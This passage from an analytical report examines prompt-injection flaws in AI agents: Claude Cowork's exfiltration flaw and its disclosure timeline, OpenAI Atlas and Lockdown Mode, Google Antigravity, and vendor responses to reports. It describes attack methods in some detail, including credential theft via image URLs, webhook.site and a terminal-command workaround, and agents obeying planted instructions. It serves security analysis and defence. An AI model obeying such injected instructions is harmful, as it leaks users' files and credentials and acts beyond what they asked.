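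*Inside Claude Cowork*, by the firm Pluto Security, provides some outside confirmation. Pluto took the product apart and found a proxy that opens and inspects traffic to Anthropic's API but passes encrypted traffic to the other approved sites unopened. Pluto reports that this proxy runs on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, so the two descriptions don't match exactly. Finding the proxy also doesn't prove that it rejects a stranger's credentials. To check that, someone would have to repeat the attack safely, with their own accounts and harmless files.

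### Dating the repair

Anthropic's engineers don't give a date for the repair, but it was in place by the time they finished their post. They mention a decision that the company made in April 2026, so they finished the post at least two and a half months after Apostol's report of 16 January.

The only dated claim comes from a personal blog. In a March 2026 update, rentierdigital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* states that Anthropic updated the virtual machine in mid-February and "partially patched" the flaw. This fits the update Anthropic promised in January. But the blogger cites no source and elsewhere puts Cowork's launch in January 2025, a year too early. An outsider should treat the claim as a lead to check and not base an accusation or a defence on it.

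The record is better for a separate flaw in the network restrictions of Claude Code. When researchers found it, Anthropic replied that it had already found and repaired the problem. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* traces the repair to a public change in the code on 27 March 2026. By then the flaw had existed for 158 days, since 20 October 2025. The exposure window is still unknown, because the date when Anthropic learned of the flaw isn't public.

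Aonan Guan, a researcher who discovered the Claude Code flaw, told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had patched it silently. A lack of release notes therefore doesn't show that Anthropic left the Cowork flaw open. Version numbers may not reveal a fix either, because Anthropic can change how Cowork behaves without updating the app. Pluto Security counted 174 remote switches that allow this. Someone with dated copies of the app could look for the first one that contained the new proxy, but might still miss a change that Anthropic made from its servers.

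The chat service, where Rehberger first found the flaw, needs its own entry in the timeline. On 18 March 2026 Luz reported that his team at Oasis Security had stolen data from it through the same upload route. The attack combined this route with two other flaws, one that hid instructions in a link to Claude and one that made the link look trustworthy. Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instruction flaw but was still working on the other two, including the upload route. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* gave the same status.

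The obvious explanation is that Anthropic had never closed the route in the chat service, though the company may have closed it after October and a later change reopened it. Either way, Luz described the route as open 144 days after Rehberger's report. Oasis Security's page is marked as updated on 27 May and still describes the work as unfinished, but it doesn't show what changed, so the original date is safer to use.

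The table gives the exposure windows that the evidence supports.

| | Claude chat service | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Window opened | 25 October 2025, with Rehberger's report | 12 January 2026, with the launch |
| Last dated evidence of an open flaw | 18 March 2026, from Luz | 16 January 2026, from Apostol |
| Shortest possible window | 144 days | 4 days |
| Dated claim of a repair | None | Mid-February 2026, from rentierdigital |
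| Window if that claim is right | Unknown | About five weeks, for a partial repair |

Four days is the minimum for Cowork, and the true figure is almost certainly higher, since Anthropic was still planning the update at that point. Anthropic may have exposed Cowork's users for months, but these sources don't prove it. The case about the chat service is much stronger, though it has received less publicity.

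The last public ruling in the timeline concerns other flaws. On 24 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic told the security firm Armadin that the isolation weaknesses Armadin had reported in Cowork did not qualify as vulnerabilities, because an attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer to exploit them.

### What Anthropic left out

The engineering post is unusually candid in some ways. Anthropic admits that its custom proxy failed, calls this its "most consequential incident", and explains the faulty assumption well enough for other companies to avoid it. A company has little to gain from exaggerating its own mistake, so the admission is strong evidence that the flaw was real and serious. The post should also settle whether the problem belonged to security or to model safety, because the engineers write that the software boundary failed and that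 the model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect.

But the post never mentions the October report or Rehberger. The engineers put the flaw under the heading "Risk we missed" and attribute its discovery to "a third-party disclosure". They describe a malicious file in a folder that the user has shared with Cowork, which matches PromptArmor's demonstration, not Rehberger's. Someone who read only this post would assume that Anthropic first heard of the problem after the launch.

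The engineers were more precise about other flaws. They write that reports about Claude Code arrived between mid-2025 and January 2026, and they date an internal phishing exercise to February 2026. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since they were writing a technical guide and may have thought a report about the chat service was irrelevant to a section on Cowork. They also thank the people and organizations that have reported flaws in Claude products, though not by name. Even so, "missed" is misleading. The Cowork team may have missed the risk, but a researcher had described it to Anthropic 79 days before the launch.

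### Who knew, and who decided

The public record shows that Anthropic had a specific report of the upload route before it released Cowork, that it had accepted the report as in scope, and that the same route worked in Cowork two days after launch. It doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic looked at the flaw and decided to ship it.

We don't even know who made the first ruling, because Rehberger quotes the message that closed his ticket but doesn't identify who wrote it. It could have been an Anthropic employee or someone who sorted reports on the company's behalf. It is also unclear what happened after 30 October. Anthropic may have corrected the ruling without passing the report to the engineers who could act on it. Or those engineers may have received it but never told the people building Cowork. The engineers later admitted that they had thought of the approved list only as a set of safe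 destinations. That fits this explanation, because anyone who had understood Rehberger's report would have known this was wrong.

Or the Cowork team may have known about the flaw and decided that it was acceptable in a research preview with clear warnings while they worked on a fix. The warnings fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence for it because they resemble those that Anthropic had published for the chat service before Rehberger reported anything. The short development time doesn't help either, because the team could have skipped a review or reviewed the product quickly and accepted the risk.

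These possibilities call for different criticisms. If the report never reached the Cowork team, Anthropic's process for handling outside reports failed twice on the same ticket, since the company had already admitted one error with it. If the team knew, someone chose to expose customers to the risk and warn them only in general terms. Critics who write that Anthropic "chose" to launch with the flaw, as rentierdigital does, assume the team knew.

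The decision on 16 January to widen the release is harder to explain as a breakdown in communication, because by then the company was publicly promising a repair. Nobody outside the company knows whether the person who approved the release had weighed the flaw or was following a schedule set before PromptArmor's post. Anthropic could answer most of this by publishing the history of Rehberger's ticket after 30 October, including the dates when the Cowork team saw it and when the repair reached users.

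## Judging whether the flaw could have been fixed

Anthropic was able to repair the Cowork flaw because the mistake was in ordinary software. But the attack also relied on Claude following instructions hidden in a document, and no developer knows how to rule that out. Outsiders can ask why a company shipped a defect that engineers know how to repair, but when nobody can remove the weakness, it makes more sense to ask how much access the company gave the product and whether it should have released it at all.

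### Why prompt injection persists

A language model reads its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. This makes the model likely to ignore instructions that a stranger puts in a web page, but nothing in the software forces it to. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

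Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form meant only for a name or an address. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. This fix isn't available for language models, which have no separate channel for data.

Blocking every outside instruction wouldn't work either, because many are legitimate. If a colleague emails to ask for the March invoice, the user may well want the agent to send it. The agent has to judge which requests its user would approve of, and an attacker can succeed with a single request that it misjudges.

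OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack of this kind. A malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

OpenAI found this attack with a language model it had trained to act as the attacker. The model tests a hidden instruction in a simulator, receives the agent's simulated response and private reasoning, and revises the instruction before making a final attempt. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. This should make attacks succeed less often, but the agent may still be vulnerable to new ones.

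### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

A company can limit the damage even if it can't stop its agent from being fooled. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, it reads text from strangers, and it can send data out. If a developer removes any one of these, the attacker can't steal the data, even if the agent obeys. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to remove without making the product much less useful.

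In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, because the user had entered the instructions. Either a network rule blocking the outside address or a rule keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped all 24 thefts.

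Engineers call rules like these deterministic because they work the same way every time, however persuasive the attacker is. They can still have gaps, as Cowork's did. They also don't prevent every harm, since an agent that can't send files out can still ruin the files it is allowed to edit.

Developers partly determine how much a fooled agent can reach. Ordinary browsers stop one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers and broke this protection in four, using hidden instructions on one page to make the agent read data from other sites. Since all seven faced the same basic problem with language models, the results probably differed at least partly because of how much access each developer gave its agent.

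### What OpenAI said about Atlas

On 21 October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Paying subscribers got a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types for the user, including on sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) lists limits on the agent. It couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other apps and files on the computer. On sensitive sites such as banks, it would pause to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run the agent logged out of their accounts.

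OpenAI released Atlas knowing about a general class of weakness, and told its customers. It wrote that instructions hidden in a web page or email could lead to the theft of data from sites the user was logged in to, and that "our safeguards will not stop every attack". It told users to weigh the tradeoffs and monitor what the agent did, and promised to "continually monitor and patch any vulnerabilities that we discover".

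Outsiders began demonstrating attacks within days. One user hid "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons on a web page, according to Fortune (2025). Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, pointed to the logged-out mode and to systems for detecting and blocking attacks quickly.

In a post on 22 December, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The press treated this as news, though OpenAI had said nearly as much at the launch. The bigger change since October was that OpenAI's automated attacker had found a new class of working attacks, so the company now knew of specific, reproduced flaws in its own product. It had already given all Atlas users a retrained model when it published the post. That is consistent with its promise to patch what it discovered, although the patch was a mitigation. The post doesn't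 include attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

Some security experts thought OpenAI shouldn't be offering such a product to the public yet. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan it was reasonable to doubt whether "the tradeoff makes sense for everyday users right now". Analysts at the research firm Gartner had gone further and warned companies to ban AI browsers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. A company's security team can act on that advice much more easily than someone who has just downloaded a free browser.

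### Lockdown Mode and the risk labels

In the December post OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees "challenging". Fifty-three days later it announced a setting that "deterministically disables" some of ChatGPT's tools. The two statements are compatible, because switching off a tool guarantees that the model won't use it, even though OpenAI can't guarantee that the model will ignore an attacker.

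OpenAI announced the setting on 13 February 2026 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, at first for organizations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. It began offering the setting to personal accounts, including free ones, on 4 June. The table shows what the setting does on a personal account, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

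| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT can't retrieve them and may not display images in its answers |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download them, but users can still upload them |
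| Connected apps | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
| Network access in Codex | Unaffected |

Lockdown Mode closes most of the ways data could leave. It doesn't stop hidden instructions from reaching the model, so a poisoned file could still cause a wrong answer. OpenAI also warns that data could still be stolen, for example through apps that an organization's administrators leave enabled.

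The security firm Check Point found an ordinary defect in Lockdown Mode that let pop-up windows in ChatGPT's preview of web pages escape the restrictions. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had patched the gap. OpenAI could fix the pop-ups, and Anthropic could fix Cowork's proxy, because both mistakes were outside the model.

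Lockdown Mode is optional. Willison liked the design but pointed out that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against someone determined to steal data. That inference is sound. OpenAI has other protections that are always on, including sandboxing and monitoring, but if it thought they were enough for everyone, it would have little reason to offer a stricter setting that disables popular features.

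OpenAI argues that most people don't need the extra protection and would lose too much by having it. In February it described the mode as meant for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives, and "not necessary for most users". It says that ChatGPT is more helpful when connected to the web and to people's apps, that some users are comfortable with the risk, and that the choice should be theirs. Stuckey made a similar point in June, saying that for people at elevated risk, the protection was worth the lost features.

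This argument has a lot of merit, because Lockdown Mode turns agent mode off entirely, and imposing it on everyone would have meant withdrawing the agent. But OpenAI could have turned the mode on by default and let people switch it off when they needed an agent, since it lets users on personal accounts do this for a single chat. Many people would probably have switched it off without much thought, but chats that didn't need an agent, such as those asking for help with a tax return, would have been safer.

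OpenAI has also broadened its description of who needs the mode. The help page now recommends it for "people and organizations that handle sensitive data", which could include anyone who shows ChatGPT a medical letter or a bank statement. They still have to know the setting exists and turn it on.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies partly on labels. Since February it has put an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features in its products that use the network, such as internet access for Codex. The label means the feature carries risks that the industry's protections don't yet fully address. OpenAI will remove a label once it decides it has reduced the risk enough for general use, but it hasn't published a threshold.

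According to OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers the labelled features outside the standard "representations and warranties" for its generally available services. The label therefore warns users of a risk and also means that OpenAI promises them less if something goes wrong.

Atlas no longer exists as a separate product. In June 2026, researchers were still tricking it and other AI browsers into leaking credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). The following month, OpenAI announced that it would shut Atlas down on 9 August. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* attributes the closure to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on a single app, so security doesn't seem to have been the reason.

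OpenAI has moved its browser agent into the ChatGPT desktop app and also offers an extension that helps inside Chrome. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists file downloads and support for logging in to accounts among the new app's improvements. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it listed the agent's inability to download files as a safeguard. OpenAI may have added other protections to compensate, but a critic should now examine the desktop app, because the limits announced for Atlas may no longer apply.

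### What a small success rate means

Even if nobody can remove a weakness, a developer can make attacks fail more often. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

These two figures are not quite consistent if attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 9.5% for p = 0.001 and n = 100. The reported figure is lower, even though an attacker who learns from failures should succeed more often than that.

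Rounding may explain the difference. A true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give about a 5.4% chance of at least one successful attack in 100 independent attempts. The attempts may also not be independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others.

Figures for an older model suggest that resistance to prompt injection varies by situation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the second figure would be more than 99%. Attacks probably failed almost every time in some situations and succeeded quickly in others. A user whose work resembles the weaker situations therefore faces a higher risk than the average suggests.

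An attack success rate of 0.1% is a small risk for one person but not for a popular product. If Claude read a million hostile documents or web pages, 0.1% would mean 1,000 successful attacks, and 0.055% would still mean 550. An attacker can reach many people with little effort because, as Anthropic points out, one hidden instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

The real number could be much higher or lower. Most attackers are less skilled than professional testers, and they usually don't know exactly how their target is set up. But an attacker can practise on their own account until they find wording that works reliably, as Rehberger did with Claude, and then use only that wording. A benchmark's average also counts the less effective attempts that such an attacker would discard.

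### Newer models

The figures for Opus 4.7 are already out of date. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explained that it had stopped using the benchmark behind them because its models were scoring too close to the maximum. On a harder replacement, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The single-attempt rate is higher than Opus 4.7's, but it comes from a different test. Opus 5 clearly improved on Opus 4.8, which had rates of 0.5% and 5.5% on the new test.

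The results for browsing improved even more. Anthropic ran professional attacks in 129 simulated settings, with ten attempts in each. Without additional safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded when Anthropic added auto mode, which checks what Claude reads for hidden instructions and blocks actions that look dangerous. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have solved prompt injection in browsers, seven months after OpenAI said a full solution was unlikely.

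Zero successes in 1,290 attempts would be a remarkable result, but it wouldn't prove that the true rate is zero. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.23% at 95% confidence, or about 2,300 successes in a million hostile encounters.

Anthropic describes auto mode as its strongest set of safeguards, but not everyone who uses Cowork has it on. Users without it still have the checks on what Claude reads, but Anthropic didn't include that setup in the browser test. In a separate coding test, it tried those checks without the rest of auto mode, and an attacker with 200 attempts at each task succeeded at least once in 4 of 40 tasks.

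Outsiders also continue to find successful attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark built around office work, reports them against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but Anthropic also has one in reporting low attack success rates.

These results make it harder for a company to excuse a release by saying that nobody can fully solve prompt injection. That may still be true, but the rate of successful attacks has fallen a lot within a year. An outsider should therefore judge each release by what was possible on its date. A company that released a browser agent in October 2025 didn't have the protections that Anthropic tested in July 2026, but one that ships a much less secure product today has to explain why it hasn't caught up.

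### Whether a warning is enough

Companies often answer criticism by saying they warned users, or that the agent asks for permission before doing anything risky. Anthropic's own data suggests that permission requests are weak protection. Claude Code originally asked before changing a file, running a command or using the network, and users approved about 93% of these requests.

That figure doesn't prove that users were careless. If only one request in a thousand was harmful, a perfectly careful user would have approved 99.9%. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be more useful, but Anthropic doesn't give it. Its engineers do report that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, and that this problem appeared within weeks.

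Anthropic responded by having Claude Code ask for permission less often. It put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocks network access by default and lets Claude change files only in the current workspace. This cut permission requests by 84%. Anthropic later added auto mode, where an AI system approves the safer actions. That system misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude goes beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic still recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox.

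The engineers also concluded that protections should depend on what users can understand. Most Claude Code users are programmers, who can often tell what a command will do. One reason the engineers give for putting Cowork in a stricter enclosure is that a non-technical worker "shouldn't be expected to judge" such commands. It is a good argument, and it also counts against Anthropic's launch advice that Cowork users watch for signs of prompt injection.

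OpenAI's advice to Atlas users had a similar problem. In December it told them to check confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as asking the agent to review their emails and take whatever action was needed. Both suggestions reduce the risk, but people use an agent to avoid supervising each step, so the more closely they follow this advice, the less they gain from the product.

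Warnings are still useful because they let cautious people stay away and give employers a reason to block a product. They work best when they describe a specific danger that the user can avoid without giving up the whole product. The label on Codex's internet setting does this fairly well, because it appears where the user makes the choice and explains what will change. A general statement that agents carry "unique risks", like the one Anthropic made about Cowork, gives people much less to act on.

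### Four questions to ask of any flaw

Whether the flaw could have been fixed depends on which part of the attack a critic means. Rehberger had suggested a repair for the upload route in the Cowork flaw before the launch, so Anthropic would need a good reason for not making one. OpenAI had no fix for prompt injection as a whole when it launched Atlas, but it limited in several ways what the agent could reach.

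Fixing a flaw may take only engineers' time and a short delay, which is a modest burden when the product handles people's private files. Losing the feature is a much larger one, and a company may reasonably refuse to accept it if the remaining risk is low. Outsiders rarely know how long a repair would take, but they can often see what it would remove from the product. For example, Anthropic's repair left Cowork able to do everything an honest user wanted, whereas full protection against data theft in Atlas would have meant giving up much of what the agent was for.

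**Could the feature have been off by default?** Turning a feature off by default is usually easier than fixing it, and outsiders can check the default by installing the product. OpenAI keeps Codex's internet access off until someone turns it on, so people who never need it aren't exposed to the risk. In ChatGPT, by contrast, users have to turn the protection on. If a company can't remove a weakness, its choice of default is some of the best public evidence of how it weighs safety against convenience.

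When an agent leaks a file, the user bears most of the loss. OpenAI offers its labelled features outside its standard warranties, which leaves more of that risk with users, whatever the law may require of the company. A company that offered to compensate victims would have a financial reason to find the next flaw before an attacker did.

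## Comparing the company with its competitors

Anthropic's release of Cowork with a reported flaw would be much stronger evidence against its promises if competitors rarely shipped such flaws than if nearly all of them did. In August 2025, Rehberger published 29 posts about attacks on AI agents. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, GitHub and several smaller companies. Every coding agent Rehberger reviewed for the series had vulnerabilities, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025*. That December, The Hacker News (2025) covered another collection of about 30 flaws in AI coding tools.

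A flaw in a company's product therefore does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The company's response is more informative because responses vary. Rehberger wrote that many vendors fixed the problems quickly, while Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, reported "an alarming number of cases" in which they did not.

Comparing a company with its competitors can only show whether it is worse than they are. If every frontier developer neglects the same weakness, none of them is excused. An average record also counts against any company that claims to be more careful than the rest.

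### Google's Antigravity

On 18 November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a coding program in which AI agents edit files, run commands and use a browser. Google based it on Windsurf, a similar product whose code it had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion.

Rehberger reported several weaknesses to Windsurf on 30 May, 172 days before Antigravity launched. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* reports that Windsurf acknowledged them within days but never answered his later questions about fixes. He published the details in August. When Antigravity came out, he tried his old attacks on it. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Antigravity had many of the same flaws.

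Two of the vulnerabilities in Antigravity let an attacker steal data. In one, instructions planted in a source file make the agent read the file where a programmer keeps passwords, then send the contents to the attacker using a tool meant for reading web pages. In the other, the agent puts the passwords into the web address of an image, and the attacker receives them when Antigravity loads the image. The security firm Tenable (2025) had reported the web-reading tool to Windsurf as well. On 5 September it suggested the simple fix of asking the user before the tool runs, and on 9 October it was still asking Windsurf for an update.

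Rehberger's posts were on the open web for about three months before the launch, and three of them concerned Jules, another of Google's own coding agents. He had also reported to Google, back when its chatbot was called Bard, that its models obey instructions written in invisible characters, a weakness Antigravity shared. Google could have found the other vulnerabilities by searching for the name of the product it had licensed, although those reports went to Windsurf and nothing public shows that Windsurf passed them on.

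Antigravity's default settings increased the risk. During setup, Google recommended letting the agent decide which commands needed the user's approval. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, testers accepted the recommended settings and asked the agent to follow an online guide that contained hidden instructions in tiny type. A default rule stopped the agent from opening a file of cloud credentials with its usual tool, so it printed the file with a terminal command. It then sent the credentials to webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and log the data sent to it.

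Google had put webhook.site on Antigravity's default list of approved sites. Anthropic made much the same mistake with Cowork's list of approved destinations. The attack on Antigravity worked only if the user had turned on its browser tools, but PromptArmor found three other ways to steal data without them.

### Candour or shipping first

Google listed two "known issues" with Antigravity on its page for bug hunters. Hidden instructions could make the program's agent leak data or run commands. Willison (2025) explained in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that reports of these issues didn't qualify for rewards, but that Google was working to fix them. Google also warned users about data theft when they first opened the program. It invited outsiders to report bugs and promised public updates while it rolled out fixes, according to Analytics Insight's *Google's Antigravity Faces Security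 Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch*.

This was more candid than a general warning that agents carry risks. A company can also reasonably decline to pay again for a discovery it has already acknowledged.

But the list seems to have come after the launch. Rehberger wrote that Google began documenting the problems once researchers started reporting them, and guessed that its security team had been "caught a bit off guard by Antigravity shipping". If he was right about the order, Google was open about the flaws after the release, but the list isn't evidence that anyone weighed them beforehand.

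Google also used its list of known issues too broadly. The security firm Mindgard found that a rules file in a software project could make Antigravity's agent overwrite one of Antigravity's global settings files. The attacker's program then ran every time Antigravity started, even if the user had removed and reinstalled Antigravity. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), the firm reported this on 19 November. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and pointed to the list.

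Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the entry on data theft without telling it, to cover "tool invocation" and "other means". Later that day, after Mindgard published its findings, Google wrote that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was required.

Mindgard was right that Google's list didn't cover its attack. In the entry on running commands, Google asked researchers to file a report if they could run commands with automatic execution switched off, as Mindgard's attack did. Anthropic had also wrongly closed a valid report and then reopened it, so a wrong first decision doesn't distinguish the two companies.

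The list also had a downside for users. PromptArmor published its attack without reporting it privately first, because Google had indicated that it already knew about the risk. Coordinated disclosure normally delays publication to give engineers time to work on a fix, and users lost that delay.

The evidence fits a rushed launch better than a deliberate decision to release the product and be open about its flaws. Rehberger called the repairs "relatively simple bug fixes". He found that Antigravity had no way to require approval before the agent used a connected outside tool, which he considered a basic control. He advised programmers to consider alternatives until Google fixed the problems, and named Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's own Gemini CLI as more mature products with better security records.

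That is one researcher's opinion of a product that was a week old. But all of these products depend on language models that attackers can fool, so the difference he saw can't be due to prompt injection alone. Since he included a Google product among the better ones, his comparison is better evidence of how Google launched Antigravity than of how the company treats security in general.

### A flaw that Google fixed

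Google handled a later report better. Antigravity's file search passed the agent's search text directly to another program, which treated any text beginning with a hyphen as an option. One option makes that program run each file it finds. An attacker could therefore have the agent create a malicious file, then run it by searching for it with that option. This worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, because the search ran before Secure Mode checked anything.

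Lisichkin, who found the vulnerability, reported it to Google on 7 January 2026, according to *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026). Google acknowledged the report that day, accepted it 17 days later, on 24 January, and marked it as fixed on 28 February, 52 days after the report. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026) dates the report to 6 January, which would make it 53 days, but the finder's own date is probably more reliable.

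Seven or eight weeks to fix the flaw is well within the 90 days some vendors promise, but slow for such a small repair. Programmers have long known to check text before passing it to another program. Lisichkin's firm, Pillar Security, waited until April to publish, so users got the fix before attackers could read about the flaw.

Google's AI bounty programme excludes prompt injection, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, but Google still paid for the report. It probably did so because the hidden instructions exploited an ordinary software mistake, so an exclusion for prompt injection doesn't necessarily cover everything an attacker can do with it.

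In February 2026, Magid and Kupchik (2026), of the security firm Lumia, wrote that Google had dealt with three issues they found in Antigravity but had not patched two others, because it did not think they crossed a security boundary.

### One attack on three companies

Comparisons are fairest when the same researchers try the same attack on several products. Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University did this with agents that work on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. These agents read text that strangers can write, such as the title of a proposed change, and also have access to a project's secret keys. The researchers got agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub itself to reveal those keys.

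SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid $100, and blocked the one command Guan had used to find the keys. Google paid $1,337 and added instructions for its model to be careful. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of its design.

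None of these responses dealt with the main problem, which was that an agent reading strangers' text could use powerful tools and read secret keys. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's own account, points out that another command could find the same keys after Anthropic's change. Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and added security advice to the documentation, which leaves much of the work of securing the tool to customers.

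The three companies are hard to rank. GitHub's first response was the worst, since it closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, and reopened it only after Guan sent evidence from the agent's own code. But GitHub had built the strongest defences. It hid some keys from the agent's commands, scanned changes for secrets and restricted network access, and Guan had to get around all three. A victim also had to assign the poisoned task to GitHub's agent, whereas the other two companies' agents could start automatically.

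Anthropic and Google both blocked the demonstrated attack without fixing the underlying weakness, so this case is poor evidence that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals. It is better evidence that the industry gives agents more access than it can protect. The size of the bounties doesn't help much in comparing the companies either, since Anthropic called the flaw critical but paid the least.

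### What other vendors accept and disclose

Most of these cases involve large companies. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh made a wider comparison, using vendors from nine AI product categories compiled by the research firm Gartner. They looked for each vendor's reporting policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. Two of the researchers separately classified 100 sampled passages about AI and agreed closely.

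Among AI vendors, 64% had some kind of reporting channel, whereas an earlier study found that 72% of the hundred largest American companies had bug bounty programmes.

The study's best-known percentages, such as 71% for policies that accept reports of prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks, come from the very small groups mentioned earlier. The summary gives 17% for hallucination, but the count is one policy in seven, or 14%. If one more company accepted hallucination reports, that figure would double.

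Anthropic and Google are better compared with other companies that build models than with all 264 vendors. Among model builders, 48% address AI flaws in their policies, compared with 18% of the whole sample. Piao and colleagues put Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta in a group of nine that actively encourage reports of AI flaws. Having a policy therefore distinguishes Anthropic from a small software firm, but not from its main competitors. The study examined what companies promise outsiders, not whether they fix the flaws outsiders find, so a vendor with an excellent policy could still be slow to fix them.

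*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers disclose about particular products. It records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, drawn from public documents and corrections from the companies. The researchers didn't test the agents. Companies provided substantive comments on only four of the 30.

Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, giving 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them (56%). The gaps were most common among agents sold to businesses, at 66%, and least common among chat products, at 44%. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others relied at best on documents about the underlying model, which can't show how the model behaves once a company gives it tools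 and access to files.

A company with an empty entry may have a safeguard that it hasn't described. But customers can't take an undisclosed safeguard into account, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic does better than its competitors on disclosure, since Claude Code was the only agent with public information for all eight safety items.

Claude Code was also one of eight agents for which the index recorded known incidents or security concerns. It may have had more problems than the 22 agents with none recorded, or researchers may have examined it more closely because it is popular and well documented.

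### How often anyone exploits a flaw

Companies have always sold software with flaws they know about, and attackers never use most of them. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks vulnerabilities, found in 2026 that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, according to YesWeHack, a bug bounty platform. That was no higher than the rate for flaws that humans found.

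These figures come from a vendor and include only exploitation that someone noticed and confirmed. They also cover flaws found with AI, most of which are not in AI products. A theft through prompt injection may look like the agent doing what its user asked, so victims could easily miss it. The true rate for agents could be higher or lower than 1.4%, and nobody seems to have measured it well.

The low rate does support the argument that if engineers can't repair everything at once, it makes sense for companies to start with the flaws that attackers are using or are likely to use, and leave some others open. The argument is weaker for a flaw with a working public demonstration in a product that reads private files, because attackers can build on the demonstration instead of starting from scratch.

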